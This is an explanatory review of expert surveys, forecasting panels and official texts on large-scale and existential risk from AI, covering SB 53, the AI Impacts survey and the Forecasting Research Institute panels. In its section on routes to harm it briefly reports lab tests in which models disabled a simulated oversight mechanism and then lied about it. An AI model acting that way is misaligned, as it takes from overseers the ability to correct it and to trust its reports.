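# Expert, public and official views on large-scale risk from AI since 2023

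## What "large-scale risk from AI" means

Large-scale risk from artificial intelligence (AI), or societal-scale risk, is the chance that AI causes harm to a whole society or the world, up to and including human extinction. Concern about this risk dates from the early days of computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The risk became a public issue in 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT came out, when scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

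Estimates of the danger have varied widely ever since. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same words for different outcomes, dates and causes.

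### Outcomes

The smallest outcome in this debate is a major harm event, roughly on the scale of an industrial disaster or a very expensive infrastructure failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute counts an event as a global catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which today means over 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

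In mid-2026 the panel's median expert thought a major harm event more likely than not by 2050, but put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by that year at only 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI advances.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential catastrophes from global ones by whether humanity can recover. The Black Death killed a third of Europe and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, but societies rebuilt. Humanity could also lose its future without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three existential endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no realistic means of regaining control over the decisions that matter.

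Sienicki and Sienicki also set out what an argument that AI could cause human extinction has to show. A hazard involving AI must have real effects, the effects must spread, intervention must fail, and the damage must reach the scale of civilisation. Survival and rebuilding must then fail too, even though people live in many places under very different conditions. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI can help to black out a city would support the early steps but not the later ones.

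The word "catastrophic" does not reliably mark any of these boundaries. California enacted SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest models, in September 2025. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, uses the word for harm on the order of a million deaths. MIT's web page on that study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also uses it for the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy, which can't be measured in deaths.

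| Source | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AGORA (SB 53) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm | For example, more than 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses |
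| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years |

A cyberattack that cost a little over $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic by the 272 experts' standard and as a major harm event by the forecasters', but it would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

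### Routes to harm

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, which may be working exactly as its makers intended. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few people have had the expertise to attempt a mass killing, and the danger is that AI removes that barrier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. The evidence is much firmer for smaller harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident records up to August 2026, rates the evidence of cyberattacks and fraud as strong and reports that incidents are rising fast.

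Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This can happen without a conscious or hostile machine, because a system may simply have learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of error would become a loss of control only if three conditions held together: the system can get round human oversight, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it with the access it needs to do damage.

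Parts of this have occurred in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, partly because agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that reason is now weaker.

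Harm can also build up gradually, without an attack or an out-of-control system, as people and institutions hand more of their work and decisions to AI. One clinical study found that doctors who had worked with AI support for three months had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That effect is modest and limited to one profession, but the larger worry is that many institutions could lose such skills at once while they rely on systems that still make mistakes. Grey and Segerie include concentrated power in the same category because, if a few companies or governments control the most capable AI, everyone else may slowly lose influence without any single decision to take it away.

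Delegating decisions to AI is not in itself an existential loss of control, however. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes existential only if no realistic way to reverse it remains. Bengio and colleagues call over-reliance of this kind "passive" loss of control, so two documents that both warn of "loss of control" may refer to quite different events.

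### Frontier models, superintelligence and the state of AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Because the set of most capable models keeps changing, lawmakers look for a criterion they can measure. Under SB 53, a model counts as frontier if its training, including later modifications, used more than 10^26 computing operations.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, so in later American documents the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

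Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems make better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. It affects risk because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, as both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed.

At the end of 2026, AI models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI could complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, though they used a stricter standard of reliability. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use it. Methods for aligning models with human intentions and for monitoring them remain imperfect.

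### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand in online discussions and spread widely in 2023. People use it to refer to different outcomes and time periods.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both see a 6% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 10% chance that it does so by 2100. Both also think that one in ten such catastrophes would kill everybody, and that extinction could happen in no other way. When asked for the probability of "doom", Ana takes it to mean extinction by 2100 and answers 1%, a tenth of 10%. Ben takes it to mean any global catastrophe by 2050 and answers 6%. A listener would think Ben six times as worried, even though their forecasts are the same.

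Suppose they also agree on a 5% chance that humanity is alive in 2100 but has permanently lost its power. A third speaker who added this to the 1% for extinction would also answer 6%, but would mean something different from Ben.

Published estimates vary in the same ways. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the risk at more than 10%, but counted only catastrophes from power-seeking AI systems by 2070. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, asked about extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" together, so its results don't show which of the two a respondent feared. Some people estimate the risk if nobody takes precautions, and others the risk that remains after the precautions they foresee. Even a well-specified estimate is incomplete, because, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out,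 scenarios with the same p(doom) can have very different consequences for economic growth and welfare.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the addresses belonged to authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Such a sample can show which beliefs go together, but it is a poor guide to how common each belief is among all AI researchers. Like any survey, it measures what respondents think about the danger, not how great the danger is.

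Forecasts can be partly checked against later events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much cybercrime loss the FBI would report for 2026, and the FBI's figures will show whose estimates were close. Checking forecasts this way requires strictly worded questions, which sometimes produce odd results. The panel also estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

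Wording can confuse the organisers as well. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after an error over a question that asked forecasters to predict other people's judgements. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 have no comparable check. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, though a good record on short-term questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster.

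People who speak publicly about AI risk are addressing an audience and often have a motive. The heads of several AI companies have put the chance of doom at about 10% to 25%, as *The Economics of p(doom)* notes, yet they continue to build AI without slowing down. Such a figure may be a sincere belief, but it may also advertise how powerful the product is or prepare the ground for rules that suit the speaker. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which collects speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes the charge that fear of doom can be used to control regulation. Sincere speakers have biases too. Carlsmith remarks that the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with most are far from a random sample, since concern about AI brought them together. A motive doesn't make a warning false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the speaker's arguments than to the number.

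An official text records a position its drafters could agree on. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. By September 2025, in the Assembly's analysis of the amended bill, the threshold was 50. Neither figure is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Similarly, if a text doesn't mention extinction, its drafters may have thought it fanciful, or one party may have refused to sign a text that contained the word.

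Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but its independent writers had full discretion over the content. The report recommends no particular policy.

### Four questions for an official text

Four questions bring out the framing of an official text, that is, its choice of harms, of responsible parties and of remedies:

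1. Which harms does it name?
2. Does it mention loss of control or extinction?
3. Whom does it hold responsible?
4. What remedy does it imply?

The remedies drafters propose tend to match the source of danger they name. Those who name criminals and foreign powers propose policing and limits on access, while those who name loss of control focus on developers and propose testing and perhaps limits on what anyone may build.

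SB 53 covers three kinds of harm: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Each harm must arise from a single incident, so the definition excludes gradual loss of skills and concentration of power, however severe they become. The bill's findings and definitions mention loss of control but not extinction. Responsibility falls on developers, most heavily on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

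The law requires developers to disclose information, but they do not need the state's permission to release a model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

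## What surveys of AI researchers found

The usual figures for how AI researchers see the risk of extinction come from a survey conducted in October 2023. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. The resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, so readers who see only the later date may think the answers are more recent than they are. Respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

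### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues tried to reach every author who had published in 2022 at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the response rate was much higher among people who were offered $50 than among those offered nothing, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders.

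About 15% of the people the survey reached took part, which is ordinary for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For the first, they assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, in the survey's terms), and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the second question, chosen at random.

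| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

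Asked about long-run effects, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

In every row of the table the mean is higher than the median, and for the first wording it is more than three times as high. A few very high answers are enough to do this. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

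0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80%

The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. Two people contribute 120 of those 160 points, and the mean of the other eight answers is 5%. If the most worried person had answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have dropped to 10% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

"The average researcher says 16%" is therefore misleading, because most readers will think a typical researcher gave that answer, when eight out of ten in the example gave a lower one. The real answers were similarly lopsided. The median can mislead too, since it would still be 5% if the two most worried people had both answered 6%. Someone who wants to pool the whole group's estimates has a reason to use the mean, but should also give the median and the share of respondents above some threshold.

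Writers often leave these details out. Grey and Segerie, for example, report a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years without giving the 5% median or mentioning that the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

### How wording changes the answers

Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so large differences between the groups probably come from the wording. The second wording, which asked about losing control of AI, drew the highest estimates. Its median was twice that of the wording covering all the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, even though loss of control is only one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

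The 100-year limit had a smaller effect. It lowered the share of respondents who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41% and left the median at 5%. Either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many paid little attention to the time limit.

The answer format also seems to matter. The question about long-run effects produced a mean of 9%, well below the other three, even though its premise that extremely capable AI will exist should, if anything, raise the estimate. Respondents had to divide 100% between the extreme outcome and four milder ones, which may have lowered their estimates for the extreme one.

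Wording had far larger effects on forecasts of when AI will match people. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the pooled forecast reached an even chance in 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the date was 2116, about 70 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. In the first group, people who named a year for a given probability expected the event in 17 years, while people who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

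The questions about extinction did much better on this test, with medians of 5% or 10% throughout. But Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey, that some respondents wrote in comments that they had disasters other than extinction in mind.

### Who answered and who did not

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take part in the survey but did not. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract people who are keen to have their voices heard and people who get less email, often junior researchers. She also names AI ethics conferences as top venues in their field, none of which were among the six venues the survey used.

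Her guess about junior researchers was partly right. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the overall rate, and that women and people in industry were also under-represented. But seniority made little difference to opinions. About 58% of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

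A more serious concern is that people already alarmed about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably over-represented, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the most worried respondents did not determine the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a small number of people can shift.

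Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end of the survey, although some critics also believed that many had skipped the extinction questions or quit when they saw them. The critics probably misunderstood because each wording went to only part of the sample. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer would still have been 5% even if the 5% who left early, and another 5% who skipped the second extinction question, had been the least worried respondents.

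That calculation can't account for the 85% who never replied. If, for illustration, only 20% of them would have given at least 10% on the first wording, compared with 47% of those who did answer, the true share among all the researchers contacted would be about 24%. The team found no sign of a gap that large, but it could compare respondents with non-respondents only on public facts such as gender, region and citations.

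In a later round, in 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a quick way to explain why, and twelve did. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as calls to slow AI down. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to measure nonresponse bias, but they confirm that some people decline because of their opinions.

### What the estimates are worth

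Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, that subject experts have often forecast badly, and that respondents who disagree this much can't all be close to the truth. Some answers were clearly careless or confused. The team discarded answers from 206 participants who said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which can't be true.

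Some of the group's technical forecasts can be checked by the end of 2026. Respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Three years later, AI has already solved famous open problems. The condition about human input makes the comparison inexact, but the forecast was clearly much too slow. Respondents did not necessarily underestimate the danger as well, since faster progress may also bring better tools for making AI safe.

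AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. First, governments deciding whether to speed up or restrict a technology already rely on guesses about the future, and a large group of informed people may guess better than whoever is in charge. Second, the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The second reason is stronger because it requires only that researchers reported their concern honestly, not that they are good forecasters.

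Another objection is that some respondents may write "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely". Most people rarely work with tiny probabilities, and they tend to give whole numbers when asked for a percentage. In a study published in 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues had some college graduates read about other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual percentage format.

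Grace replies that a researcher who had one in a million in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have little reason to answer 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. Thinking more about the subject does not seem to lower the estimates either. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, although worried people may think about the subject more.

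These replies make it unlikely that most respondents meant something close to zero, but 5% is still a rough estimate. Respondents chose this round number quickly, in a survey that took about 16 minutes, and someone who wrote 5% might have been equally comfortable with 2% or 8%.

### Concern about other harms

Extinction was a small part of the survey. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The largest shares chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for these five:

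- AI makes it easy to spread false information: 86%
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- AI helps dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsens economic inequality: 71%

Misinformation came first in the survey's ranking, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. The ranking doesn't separate how likely respondents thought each harm was from how bad they thought it would be, so misinformation may have come first because it was already happening.

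Despite their concern, researchers were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to work on reducing the risks of AI, but more than half thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

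A team at University College London ran an even larger survey, of 4,260 researchers, in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 71% of them had doctorates, and they answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying. The team asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that researchers' main worries are very different from the existential threat in the headlines.

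This finding is more consistent with the 2023 results than it seems. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction can still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is certain and immediate. An open question about the greatest worry ranks concerns without measuring how likely respondents think each one is.

The London survey also has a weaker sample. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, points out that only 4% of the people invited responded and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

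### Whether opinion has moved

Researchers' estimates of the worst outcomes changed little between 2016 and 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run effect was 5% in the first round, in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023. The questions hardly changed between those rounds, so the results are comparable. The median for an extremely good effect fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68%.

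Between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner but did not become more worried about it. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean chance respondents gave to an extremely bad effect fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the first wording of the direct question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

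Surveys by other teams are harder to compare with the series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey sent to all 2,652 authors at two major 2018 conferences. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad effect was only 2%. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team had reworded many of the questions, so the lower figure does not show that worry dipped in 2019 and then recovered.

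In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic. Grace and colleagues review both results, which are compatible with a median of 5%.

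No published survey conducted since 2023 seems to have repeated the extinction questions with a comparable sample. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in July 2025 Grace replied to a forum post, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results "should be out soon". They do not appear to have come out by December 2026. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first wording to 241 language models and still had to use the 1,321 answers from 2023 as the human benchmark.

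No recent study shows whether AI researchers as a group have become more or less worried since 2023. Field's survey is far smaller, and the expert study of 24 kinds of risk had a different purpose and sample. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from 2012 and 2013, though it can look like a new survey because a copy went online in August 2025.

Comparing results from different groups could easily suggest a false trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that used an adapted version of the first wording with the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The speaker was Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median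 estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure from 2023.

Few of the 89 respondents were academics, and all had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, a condition that was not in the researchers' question. After the talk, their median answer rose to about 70%.

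## What forecasters predict

Forecasting panels are more demanding to take part in than surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues. The organisers define each outcome strictly, set a date for it and ask participants to write down their reasons. They then score the answers to questions that are resolved within a few years.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, explains that they refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the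 median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by then, about twice their figure for AI, but thought them only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

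The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who volunteered. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a wider gap among 22 participants whom the institute recruited because they disagreed, with one camp's forecast at 20% and the other's at 0.12%.

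The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. There is some evidence that people who do this well also make better short-term forecasts. Among both AI experts and superforecasters, those who did it well tended to see less risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for the whole group. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew. The link between doing well at this task and seeing less risk is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates.

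### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

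Both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that, across four such measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

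Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may therefore have had a better sense of where AI was going, even though the two groups scored equally overall.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to give more weight to a panel's median than to any one member's p(doom), at least on questions of this kind.

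### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A median from this panel is the middle of a wide range of forecasts and doesn't indicate a consensus.

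The panel's main advantage over earlier surveys is that it can ask the same people a question again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports a first test from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a scale of technologies that goes up to 10, with electricity at 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals barely changed their forecasts, but about 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

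The panel addressed large-scale risk in its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it occurs, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by that year. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next from military systems.

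These probabilities are high, but the threshold is fairly low at 50 deaths, fewer than a single airliner crash can cause. They also don't imply pessimism about AI as a whole, since a few weeks earlier 57.5% of the panel's experts had predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

For a global catastrophe the numbers are far smaller, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for them under different assumptions about AI progress. In its slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The median expert's forecasts of an AI-related global catastrophe were:

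| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rapid minus slow (percentage points) | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The institute's headline figure, a roughly fivefold increase in risk, is correct for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is about twelvefold, but it adds less than one percentage point because the base is so low. The ratio probably shrinks later because very capable AI could still exist in 2050 or 2090 even if progress is slow up to 2030, which makes the two scenarios more alike.

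The experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, their median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares depend on what counts as AI-related. Forecasters whose shares were high argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with low shares thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial.

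The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. Comparing that figure with the panel's forecasts doesn't show that experts have become calmer since 2022, because the two groups have different kinds of members. The tournament had about 30 AI experts, in a group that drew heavily on people who already worked on existential risk. The panel has more than ten times as many experts, and many of them are economists or policy specialists.

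Speed also affected the panel's forecasts of harm that falls short of mass death:

- Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.
- With rapid progress, experts saw a chance of about 25% that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about AI, they expected the number of authoritarian states in that group to stay roughly where it is.

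Experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace state action.

### What a conditional forecast leaves open

The 10% figure for 2100 is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. Anyone who quotes it as "experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" has dropped the assumption. To get from conditional forecasts to an overall risk, a forecaster has to weight each one by the probability of its scenario:

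overall risk = (chance of slow progress × risk if slow) + (chance of moderate progress × risk if moderate) + (chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid)

Suppose a forecaster accepts the experts' risk figures for 2050, 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid, and puts the risk with moderate progress at 3%. If she thinks slow progress is 30% likely, moderate 45% and rapid 25%, her overall risk estimate is 0.3% + 1.35% + 1.25%, or 2.9%. If a run of impressive new models then persuades her that slow progress is 10% likely, moderate 30% and rapid 60%, her estimate rises to 4%, even though she thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before.

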